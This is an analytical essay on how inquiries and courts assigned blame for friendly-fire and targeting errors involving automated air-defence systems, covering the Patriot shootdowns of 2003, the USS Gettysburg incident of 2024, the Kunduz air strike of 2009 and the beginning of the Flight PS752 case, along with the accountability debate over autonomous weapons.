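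Investigators for Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British Board, by contrast, listed eight contributory factors, only one of which was the aircraft's IFF. Most of the others concerned how the Army had set up Patriot and prepared its crews. The Board also criticised the instructions given to aircrew about flying without IFF, so it was not simply defending the RAF.

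The Board described the launch as the crew's own act and did not specify the firing mode. Hawley's account implies that batteries were already using automatic mode. If this battery was, the crew may have only allowed the launch to proceed.

### The F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired on the battery. Nobody was hurt.

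Commanders now wanted a second check before Patriot fired. Hawley reports that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April 2003 Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from the Karbala area in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

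Hawley's version differs on that last step. The system had reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker and found White's jet.

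The false track also casts doubt on the second battery's confirmation. According to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. A second source helps an operator only if it does not share the first one's fault. The crews treated the second radar as independent evidence, but the false track may have appeared because both radars were following the same jet.

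The Post's account does not give a decision time or an IFF reading for this shot. If Hawley is right, IFF could have helped little, because a query sent towards an imaginary missile gets no answer even if the nearest friendly jet has a working transponder.

The difference between the two versions matters for liability. If the command centre ordered a launch, someone deliberately decided to attack. On Hawley's account, the director misunderstood the effect of his order and then failed to stop the attack it started. An Army board recommended that the director receive a reprimand from a general for not terminating the engagement after the missile launched. In effect, the board wanted to punish him for breaching his duty to supervise.

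Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. He accused the board of judging in hindsight and said that the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about the crews. The published summary gave no detail about the violation.

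The timing supports Hawley, at least partly. Commanders had introduced the standby arrangement no more than ten days earlier, so nobody could have practised with it for long. It also made "ready" an order to prepare in one mode and permission to fire in the other. A director should know which mode his batteries are in, but the people who devised the arrangement should have foreseen that somebody would eventually forget.

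### What the crews had practised

The British Board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were "fully trained", but that their training had contributed to the accident. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not the threats specific to Iraq, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

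Ding cites evidence that operational tests had already shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training.

"Fully trained" did not mean experienced, either. A 2004 newspaper report preserved in the AI Incident Database called the Tornado's Patriot crew inexperienced.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about Patriot as a whole. Its unclassified summary describes a system that operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days.

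Those numbers make even very good software dangerous. If it had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew taught to trust the software's label would have had no reason to suspect this.

The panel also criticised the crews' equipment. The encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The panel wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

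The Army had a reason to teach crews to trust Patriot. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the panel counted eight successes and one probable success. None caused damage or deaths. A crew that questioned every label might have let one through, perhaps with a chemical warhead, which coalition planners feared. The Army's mistake was to teach crews to trust the system equally for every kind of target, when the software was much less reliable at telling missiles from aircraft than at hitting missiles.

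### Why supervision demands more expertise

Hawley's review began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school. Vane asked how to establish vigilance in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was troubled by crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. But the project, as Ding recounts, eventually covered 20 years of Patriot's development and warned against blaming the crews too much.

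Hawley argues that a more automated weapon often needs a more skilled operator, not a less skilled one. Someone who controls a system by hand is always following what it is doing, whereas someone who only monitors it has to notice a fault, work out what is happening and take over in the time the manual operator would need just to act. The monitor also has more components to watch and, after long periods without errors, learns to see checking as a waste of effort.

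To overrule a label, an operator also has to understand how the software produced it and which situations cause errors. Operators seldom need this knowledge in routine work. Simulators can help, but Hawley notes that it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which a person's judgment is most needed.

Before 2003, Army training concentrated on certifying people for the crew rotation, and the Army's own board criticised its emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley wanted crews to work through "tough cases" that stretched their skill, and to learn from experience when to trust the system. He thought that without such training, a crew turned Patriot into a fully automatic weapon in practice, whatever its official mode.

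His own argument leaves open whether training can ever be enough. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this work, and called reliable supervision of a complex automated system an "unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. He did not oppose automation and accepted that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who intervened too much. But if even well-prepared people often fail at a task, a force cannot meet its own obligations just by assigning someone to do it.

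Ding is more sceptical about training and doubts that more experienced Patriot crews would have prevented much, because the IFF problems left them so little time and information to overrule the software. He mainly blames how the Army bought the system. Raytheon used a "waterfall" method, in which developers fix the requirements at the start and users test the product only when it is nearly finished. By then the basic design is too expensive to change, and operators have to cope with its weaknesses. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar case for certifying new weapons before the Pentagon signs a contract, since fielding a system largely sets the conditions for overseeing it.

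Ding is persuasive about where the weaknesses came from, and Hawley agrees with him about the waterfall method. But Ding probably underrates how much training could have helped, even without any repair to the software. The British Board thought that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and a crew who knew that a descending jet can look like an anti-radiation missile would have had a reason to wait. In the F/A-18 case, it might have been enough for the director to remember that "ready" meant "fire".

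### What the Army changed

The quickest change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They now needed permission for each engagement, although ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask. Hawley thought this took Patriot "out of the fight". No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

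The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change. It added oversight to firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses. Instructors began teaching crews how to question a classification by checking it against other information in the system. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course that researchers built so that less experienced launch-control crews could practise decisions in complex situations.

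Hawley was unimpressed by the rest. The Army had mostly added material to old courses without making them much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of later software, crews made the same sorts of mistakes when something unexpected happened. Hawley had been giving the Army similar advice for 25 years and may have been impatient, but repeated errors in the Army's own tests are better evidence than his opinion alone.

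### The Gettysburg's night

Training and policy can also vary between services that use similar technology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and treats such differences as a source of automation bias. In 2024, the Aegis crew of USS Gettysburg made an error similar to those of the Patriot crews in 2003.

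The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed rebel movement in Yemen. The cruiser rejoined the group in the Red Sea on 18 December 2024, only three days before the group carried out its first strikes in Yemen. It had taken no part in planning them, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes at length from the Navy's investigation.

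Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a timeline of the evening in Universal Time. The strikes began at about 17:00. From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, the Gettysburg was without Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Houthis replied with drones and missiles sooner than anyone had expected, and commanders reassigned strike jets to help defend the group. This surprised the ship's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

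As the jets came back, people on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s still in the air were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship then identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. At about 23:25, early on 22 December local time, the Gettysburg fired at the first. The pilot and weapons officer saw the missile turn towards them, ejected before it hit, and survived. A minute later a second missile missed the other jet by one or two aircraft lengths. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

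The strike group's lawyer was among the first to notice that something was wrong, seeing friendly symbols at 23:25 on what others had taken for a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain let almost five minutes pass without ordering a cease-fire. Because the two shots came about a minute apart, a quick order might have prevented the second, but probably not the first.

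### Broken IFF and missing practice

The ship's equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16 dropped out repeatedly. The IFF system showed outdated information and sometimes failed to match its replies to the right tracks. A helicopter landing had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The Navy later traced part of the IFF trouble to software that also affected other ships.

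The watch team did not know that IFF was down. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This error is easy to make because a missing reply looks the same on the screen whatever its cause. Suppose a working IFF set gets a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft. A missile never replies, so a missile is 100 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply. If the set has failed, it gets no reply from either, and the crew cannot use a missing reply to tell them apart.

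An operator therefore needs to know whether the IFF equipment is working before drawing any conclusion from a missing reply. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not have known that the jet's transponder had failed. The Gettysburg's crew had a better chance of recognizing a fault. Several watch-standers told investigators that the ship's IFF failed frequently, but the faults were not properly reported up the chain of command, so each watch could start its shift assuming that everything worked.

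Practice with the carrier might have exposed some of this. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. A strike group official told investigators that he or she would have liked a joint exercise "longer than two days", with time to find out what did not work and try again. Instead the group had to finish each item on the list and move to the next. Hawley had made a similar criticism of Patriot training, where completing a drill counted as being ready.

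Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes a senior Navy official as saying that fleet commanders certify units for deployment only if they are "manned, trained and equipped". Yet the investigators found that watch-standers on the ship and in the wider force lacked proficiency. As on the Vincennes, meeting the Navy's requirements had not shown that people could do the particular task that went wrong. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

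### The captain and his watch team

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three causes: too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior seems about to make a mistake. People at several levels missed warning signs or did not voice their concerns, and they relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

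Speaking up only works if people have information to support their doubts. On the Vincennes, an officer suggested that the target might be an airliner, and it made no difference. On the Gettysburg, many of the people who should have objected shared the captain's mistaken view of the situation. A rule that juniors must challenge the captain is useful, but much more useful if someone also tells them when the identification friend or foe (IFF) system is down.

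Investigators blamed Hodges most. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given the "totality of information available" to him. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him and that his team could not help him regain a clear understanding of the situation. But they thought he had been able to understand and reduce both the equipment faults and the crew's lack of proficiency.

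That seems fair if Hodges knew of the recurring failures, or would have known with reasonable attention. His surprise at the reassigned jets also counts against him, because he knew that the plan had changed and that friendly aircraft were doing unexpected things, which was a reason to check again before firing. But he had raised the problem with his superiors, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. If the target had been a real cruise missile, a captain who waited to be sure could have lost his ship.

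His superior's admission supports sharing the blame. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have led people to question more and give better support. He was describing a failure of preparation that no operator could have corrected in the last minute.

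### How the inquiries divided the fault

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | Followed the rules; no negligence | Broke launch procedures; the director did not stop the attack | Missed warning signs and did not challenge the decision |
| Commanders | Weak rules of engagement and airspace planning | Standby arrangement open to confusion, on Hawley's account | Captain most at fault; fleet commander admitted misjudging the risk |
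| Training | Taught trust, with little on false alarms | Rote drills, according to the Army's board | Too little practice with the strike group |
| Equipment | Broad missile criteria, failed IFF, missing communications equipment | Radar interference, on Hawley's account | Failing IFF and Link 16 |
| Known personal consequences | None | Army board recommended a reprimand; Central Command reported no discipline | Action against operators, with details withheld |

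The inquiries judged people by different standards. Central Command cleared the Tornado's Patriot crew because they had followed their procedures. General Crist had excused the captain of the Vincennes based on the information the captain had. The Gettysburg investigators asked what information was available, which can include facts that had not reached the captain. Their test is the closest to the ordinary idea of negligence, under which a person can be at fault for not knowing something they should have known. It suits a captain, who has some control over how his team reports to him, but would be harsh on a junior operator, who cannot choose what appears on the screen.

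No inquiry in these cases publicly held a manufacturer accountable. Ding argues that military boards, which operators usually staff, tend to avoid examining procurement. He notes that the Vincennes report does not mention RCA, the company that developed Aegis. After the Gettysburg incident, Navy officials praised their suppliers for correcting software faults quickly but did not say publicly whether a company should have found those faults before a ship went into combat.

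The consequences for operators were not proportionate to the harm. Three men died in the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003, and Central Command reported no discipline for either. White's father did not want any, and told The Washington Post that he did not hold "these young men responsible". Nobody died in 2024, but the Navy acted against "all the operators involved". According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, an official said that this could mean anything from requalifying for a watch position to administrative procedures under military law. The official felt no obligation to publish the results, and the Navy has announced no prosecution for dereliction of duty.

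Even the captain's case is only partly public. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025 and treats his removal as a sanction. But the published report does not name him, according to The War Zone, and the Navy blacked out any punishments before releasing it. By contrast, the Navy said publicly that it had dismissed the Truman's captain after a collision because it had lost confidence in him.

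Privacy may encourage people to speak more freely to investigators, because a mistake will not follow them for life. But the aircrew in the Gettysburg incident were upset at an apparent lack of accountability, and investigators thought this was why details had leaked onto social media. The Navy could have protected names and still published which failures led to which sanctions. Other operators would then have learned what the Navy expects of them when a label on the screen is wrong.

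The 2026 war with Iran has brought more friendly-fire losses. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* reports that, according to unnamed sources, Kuwaiti friendly fire downed an American fighter pilot about a month before he was shot down again over Iran. Without an official finding, it is too early to say whether the Kuwaiti crew, their orders or their equipment were at fault. Abraham's *Iran war*, in Gulf News, counts four American jets lost to apparent friendly fire. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that Central Command has confirmed an F-16 pilot ejected on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

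## The 2009 Kunduz air strike and the criminal law's threshold

No autonomous weapon took part in the air strike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, on 4 September 2009. Colonel Georg Klein of the German army watched aerial video, put questions to a single informant and ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. He believed that only insurgents stood around them, but villagers were there too, some of them children. The case matters because a prosecutor and several courts then reviewed a targeting decision that rested on a sensor feed and thin information, as decisions at a weapon console often do. (The American strike on a Kunduz hospital in 2015 was a separate event.)

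The victims of the Patriot and Gettysburg crews were military aircrew, whom the law-of-war duty to take precautions does not protect. That duty did protect the villagers at Kunduz, so the German authorities had to decide how much a person must know before a mistaken attack becomes a crime.

### The video and the informant

The fullest account of the night is in *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010), the decision in which Germany's federal prosecutor, the Generalbundesanwalt, closed the criminal case. Klein commanded the Kunduz base of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. He had reason to fear the tankers, because intelligence in July had warned of a vehicle-bomb attack on the base and insurgents had stolen another tanker nine days earlier. On 3 September his troops fought their heaviest battle yet in Kunduz,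 and his reaction force could not return before noon the next day.

The Taliban seized the tankers that afternoon. At about 18:15 both got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, seven kilometres from the base. Taliban leaders went to a village mosque to demand help, and people came with canisters for the fuel, some from more than ten kilometres away. Around midnight the command post received a message that described the new arrivals as more insurgents.

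A surveillance aircraft found the tankers at about 00:15. On the screen, Klein saw a group of people around them and a row of vehicles parked along both banks. He and his staff took the vehicles for a barrier against attack. His air controller, a staff sergeant, estimated up to 70 people. Later military inquiries put the number at about 100.

At 00:48 the aircraft left because it was low on fuel. ISAF headquarters would send a replacement only if troops were in contact with the enemy, so Klein declared that they were, although they were not. Two American F-15s arrived and watched the sandbank for at least 20 minutes. Klein chose 500-pound bombs over the heavier ones the pilots recommended, and the bombs fell at 01:49.

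| Check | What Klein learned | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared video | The position of people and vehicles | Who was a civilian, since people appeared as spots of heat |
| Search for weapons by the first aircrew | Small arms and rocket-propelled grenades were present | Whether everyone carried a weapon |
| At least seven calls to the informant | "Only insurgents" each time | Whether the informant was right |
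| Request to his own operations centre | No further information | Who was on the sandbank |
| Low pass to scatter the crowd, which the F-15 pilots suggested | Nothing, because he refused it | |

The informant was the only source for the claim that no civilians were present. Klein had grounds to trust him, because the informant had been reliable a few days before and described movements on the sandbank that matched the video. A captain who relayed the questions told Klein that nobody could ever be completely sure of a source, but that he had no specific doubts about this one.

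Seven calls to one informant provided much weaker evidence than reports from seven sources would have. If an informant misjudges a crowd one time in ten, seven informants who reached their views independently would all be wrong only once in ten million cases. One informant who has misjudged the crowd can repeat the mistake in all seven calls, so the chance of error stays close to one in ten. The calls did help Klein learn whether the situation had changed. The video could confirm that people were emptying the tankers, but villagers collecting free fuel would have looked much the same as insurgents.

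Nobody has established how many people died. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) collects the estimates. The prosecutor thought about 50 people had been killed or injured, most of them Taliban. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, including 30 civilians, while the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 dead civilians. A German parliamentary inquiry found estimates of civilian deaths ranging from 14 to 113. Germany paid $5,000 for each of 91 dead and 11 injured people without accepting a legal duty to do so.

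### What the prosecutor had to prove

The main charge was a war crime under Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law, which parliament passed in 2002 to match the statute of the International Criminal Court. Article 11 punishes anyone who launches an attack and "anticipates with certainty" that it will cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage, so suspecting that civilians might be present is not enough.

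The prosecutor closed the case on 16 April 2010. He believed Klein's statement that he had expected no civilian casualties, so the question of certainty hardly arose. The others in the command post had assumed the same, and nothing in the radio recordings contradicted them. Klein had also shown restraint earlier that evening, when he decided against bombing an abandoned German truck because a building stood 65 metres away.

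Ordinary murder was a separate question, since Klein had meant to kill the people on the sandbank. The prosecutor found the elements of murder present but held that an attack lawful under the law of war is not a crime. He thought this one was lawful because the tankers and the fighters were military targets and Klein had no reason to suspect that civilians were there. He noted that it was the middle of the night, that the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, and that it was Ramadan. Lawyers for Abdul Hanan, a farmer whose sons, aged 12 and 8, died in the strike, argued that Ramadan was a reason to suspect that civilians were there, because many stay up late during it.

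The prosecutor also wrote that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. This alternative argument is the most troubling part of the decision because it suggests that a much better check might have made no difference to the criminal case.

The certainty requirement also favours people who know little. An officer who had called the informant once, or not at all, would have been no more certain than Klein that civilians were present. Article 11 therefore gives a commander little reason to check. The incentive to check has to come from the duty to take feasible precautions, which affects whether the attack was lawful and so whether the commander has a defence to ordinary criminal charges.

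Hanan's lawyers wanted the prosecutor to investigate Klein for negligent manslaughter, arguing that he had been careless in concluding that no civilians were there. The prosecutor answered that a lawful attack could not be any offence under the ordinary criminal code. If that is right, a negligence charge depends on the same question as the civil case, which is whether Klein did everything feasible to verify the target.

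Parliament's inquiry was more critical than the prosecutor. It concluded in 2011 that Klein had made procedural mistakes and broken some of ISAF's rules of engagement. It also found that he should not have ordered the strike, but that his decision was understandable because he had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers. The prosecutor considered the rules of engagement irrelevant because ISAF had adopted them for political reasons and they protected civilians more than international law required.

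A force can still discipline an officer for breaking its own rules, but according to the German government, a preliminary disciplinary inquiry found no grounds for disciplining Klein. ECCHR, the human-rights group that has supported Hanan, notes that Klein was later promoted to brigadier general.

### Whether Klein had exhausted the feasible checks

Hanan and a woman who had lost her husband, the father of her six children, sued Germany for compensation. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, rejected their claims on 6 October 2016. Wedel's *Afghanistan, Bombing of a Civilian Truck* gives extracts from the ruling in English.

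The judges held that international law gives individuals no right to compensation for breaches of the law of war, because only their own state can make such a claim. They also held that Germany's law on state liability does not cover harm German forces do to foreigners in combat abroad. One of their reasons was that the threat of damages would make Germany a less useful ally and might even end its humanitarian missions. The result resembles *Koohi*, in which American judges dismissed the Flight 655 suits. Unlike the Americans, the German judges also considered whether the officer had been at fault.

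The judges set a demanding standard, under which those who plan an attack must try "to exhaust all available means of reconnaissance and communication" to make sure that the target is military. They thought Klein had met it through the video, the seven calls and the pilots' own assessment. They excused his refusal to allow a low pass because nothing had suggested that civilians were present, and because a warning would have let the Taliban escape.

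The plaintiffs said the pilots had recommended a low pass five times because they seriously doubted that the people below were fighters. The judges found no such doubt in the radio transcript. That may be a fair reading, but the court seems to have given too little weight to how much Klein's decision depended on one informant. All the other evidence was consistent with a mixed crowd of fighters and civilians. The tankers were also stuck, so Klein had more time than most people who must decide whether to fire, although he could not know how much.

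The Federal Constitutional Court turned Hanan down three times. In December 2014 it declined to consider his complaint about access to the investigation file. In 2015 it refused to reopen the criminal investigation, because the prosecutor's decision was not arbitrary and eyewitnesses could not have shown that Klein knew for certain that civilians would die. On 18 November 2020 it declined to consider Hanan's complaint about the compensation ruling, so that ruling stood.

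### What the Strasbourg court decided

Hanan had meanwhile complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated his sons' deaths effectively. The court ruled on 16 February 2021 that Germany had. Its test was whether the investigation could establish the facts, determine whether the use of force was justified, and identify and, if appropriate, punish those responsible. The court did not decide whether the strike was lawful or whether a criminal code should require certainty.

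The judges criticised some of the early investigation. Soldiers under Klein's command were the first to inspect the site. They arrived almost 11 hours after the bombs fell and found no bodies. Klein took part in some of the interviews, which the judges said he should not have done. But the case depended on what he had believed, and investigators had immediately secured the radio recordings and infrared images, which nobody could tamper with.

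Similar records will matter even more when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. The log should preserve what the operator could see, including any warnings and when they appeared. It cannot prove what the operator noticed, but without it a court would depend largely on the accused's own account.

### Judgment on the information available at the time

All the German decisions relied on the rule that a court judges an attack on the information reasonably available when the person decided to launch it, not on what came to light afterwards. Germany made a declaration to that effect when it ratified Additional Protocol I. The treaty's wording supports the rule, because it refers to the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause".

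In the Federal Court's formulation, a commander is not to blame for circumstances that he "neither knew nor could know". The rule therefore does not excuse an honest mistake if a feasible check would have revealed the facts, and an officer who avoids looking at the screen cannot defend himself by saying he did not see what it showed.

The case of the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes shows how much the second half matters. A test of certainty would clear him because he honestly believed the airliner was descending, even though his own console showed the correct altitude.

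Suppose a supervised air-defence system labels an airliner "hostile" and the operator lets it fire. The available information includes the label, the aircraft's height, the published air routes and any sign that the IFF equipment has failed. If every check that was feasible in the time supported the label, the operator is not at fault, whatever the result. If the screen showed an aircraft climbing along a civil route and the operator had time to look, the operator failed to verify the target by accepting the label.

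Klein had well over an hour to decide, whereas the operator may have 40 seconds, so most of what the operator can know in that time must come from earlier training. The force may also have information that the person at the console lacks. The Patriot crews of 2003 could not have known about a fault that the Army had found in tests but left out of their training. The officials who received the test results could have known about it, and under the rule they have no excuse for the omission.

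### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Whether an operator's mistake is a crime depends on the mental element of the offence. The most demanding standard is intent, which here includes knowing that civilians are almost certain to die. Recklessness means being aware of a substantial risk and taking it without good reason. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed.

Three hypothetical operators let the system fire at the airliner. The first has learned that the label is unreliable when an aircraft sends no IFF reply, and that she should then compare the track with the civil air routes. She has time to check but does not. The second has had no such training and trusts the label. The third sees an alert that the IFF equipment has failed, understands it, and lets the system fire without checking anything else.

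| Standard | Trained operator who skips the check | Untrained operator | Operator who ignores a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent or near-certainty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless the warning left almost no doubt |
| Awareness of a substantial risk | Guilty only if she thought of the risk at the time | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty, unless there was a good reason to fire |
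| Negligence | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty if nothing else on the screen raised doubt | Guilty, unless firing was still reasonable |

These outcomes assume that the operator had a duty to intervene and enough time to do so. An operator might have a good reason to fire if, for example, the object was seconds from the ship and a real missile would have killed the crew. A trained operator who made the check and was still misled should be acquitted under every standard.

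Under a test like Article 11, all three would probably go free. That is a serious weakness for any system that depends on supervision, because the operator who ignored a plain warning is treated the same as the one nobody had trained. A recklessness test would distinguish them much better, because a prosecutor can use the alert in the log to show that the third operator knew of a specific danger.

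Training is weaker evidence of recklessness. Knowing from a course that software sometimes makes mistakes is different from realising that it may be making one now. Klein also knew in general that informants could be wrong. To prove that he was reckless, a prosecutor would have needed evidence that he thought civilians might well be on this sandbank. The repeated calls could support either side, since they may show worry or care. A conviction for recklessness seems unlikely on the published evidence.

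The argument over the low pass also shows that a warning has to state the specific doubt. The pilots suggested scattering the crowd, but the judges did not accept that the pilots had expressed doubt about who was in it. A console that displays "confidence 62%" is similarly unclear, because the operator can't tell from it what might be wrong. A message such as "No IFF replies received from any aircraft for ten minutes" gives the operator something to check and gives a court better evidence of what the operator knew.

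Under a negligence standard, a trained operator could be convicted, but better training would make conviction easier because the operator could have known more. Someone who avoided the training might be safer in court. One remedy is to treat taking charge of the console without the necessary training as a fault in itself, at least if the operator knew of the gap and could refuse. A conscript whom an officer orders to the console usually cannot refuse, so the officer is the better defendant, either for personal negligence or, if its narrower conditions are met, through command responsibility.

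### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

In a 2023 article, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that people already escape punishment for mistakes in war, and that autonomous weapons create no special problem here. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime. Nor does one who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions, as long as the soldier did not suspect that it might. Heller would worry about an accountability gap for autonomous weapons only if it were larger than the one that exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks the weapons will identify targets more accurately than people who are tired, frightened or biased.

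The criminal case against Klein closely fits Heller's description. Once the prosecutor accepted that Klein had genuinely believed only insurgents were present, how he had formed that belief made little difference.

Marta Bo, in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), accepts that the accountability gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She points out that the law of war crimes mainly punishes intended harm, and that calling something a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process. She expects the law to change as people do less targeting and more supervising. Prosecutions would then more often concern a failure to intervene, and the mental element would move from direct intent towards knowledge and risk. The main question would be whether the accused could foresee and understand the danger of using the system.

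Bo also rejects the comparison Heller relies on. Armed forces have few figures on how often soldiers misidentify targets, so nobody can say with confidence that a machine does better. A system's accuracy in tests may not hold in a different war. And many errors come from people and software together, as when engineers train a classifier on too few examples of civilians and an operator then trusts its output.

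A lower error rate is not enough to support Heller's argument. Suppose crews misidentify one target in 100 and make 100 attacks, while an autonomous system misidentifies one in 500 but makes 2,000 attacks because it is quick and cheap. The crews make one mistake and the more accurate system makes four. Heller's argument also depends on the operators' trust being genuine. His own missile example excuses only a soldier who did not suspect a malfunction, so it does not excuse an operator who saw the alert and carried on. He and Bo may disagree less about that operator than their articles suggest.

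The law would have to change for Bo's argument to apply to offences that require certainty, such as the one in Article 11. A German court could not convict a reckless operator of that crime merely because doing so would be good policy. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the operator knew of a particular risk and had a real opportunity to act. And because every weapon sometimes fails, they would have to show that this risk was too high to take in the circumstances. If armed forces kept no record of warnings and training, few such cases would succeed.

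Bo also recognises the opposite danger, that courts may blame operators because they are the easiest people to identify, even when others had more control over the outcome. She cites the idea of a "forced" error, one that earlier decisions in the system made inevitable. The untrained operator in the example above made such an error, or something close to it. Punishing risk-taking is therefore fair only if it also applies to people who knew about the fault and sent the weapon or its crew into service anyway. They had longer to think about the risk than the operator, and they are more likely to have put what they knew in writing.

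## Flight PS752 and the conviction of a missile crew

Colonel Klein was not tried because the prosecutor accepted that he had honestly taken the crowd for insurgents. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which had just left Tehran for Kyiv, and killed all 176 people on board. The unit's commander seems to have made an equally honest mistake about the airliner, but a military court sentenced him to 13 years in prison. He could be punished mainly because his unit was under orders not to fire without permission.

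### A launcher that had lost north

About four hours earlier, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American forces used, in retaliation for the US drone strike that killed Major General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected the Americans to strike back, so the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps positioned mobile air-defence units around the capital, some of them in the flight path of its international airport.

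The unit that fired was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and missiles. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which a forensic team wrote with access to classified intelligence, describes how it works. One radar searches the sky and another tracks the chosen target. The crew of three or four can hit objects up to 16 kilometres away and 6 kilometres high. After launch, the vehicle steers the missile by radio until it explodes close to the target. Because an operator picks the target and launches the missile, the Tor was working as a semi-autonomous weapon system by the Pentagon's definition. The operator can probably still make the missile miss after launch by cutting off its guidance.

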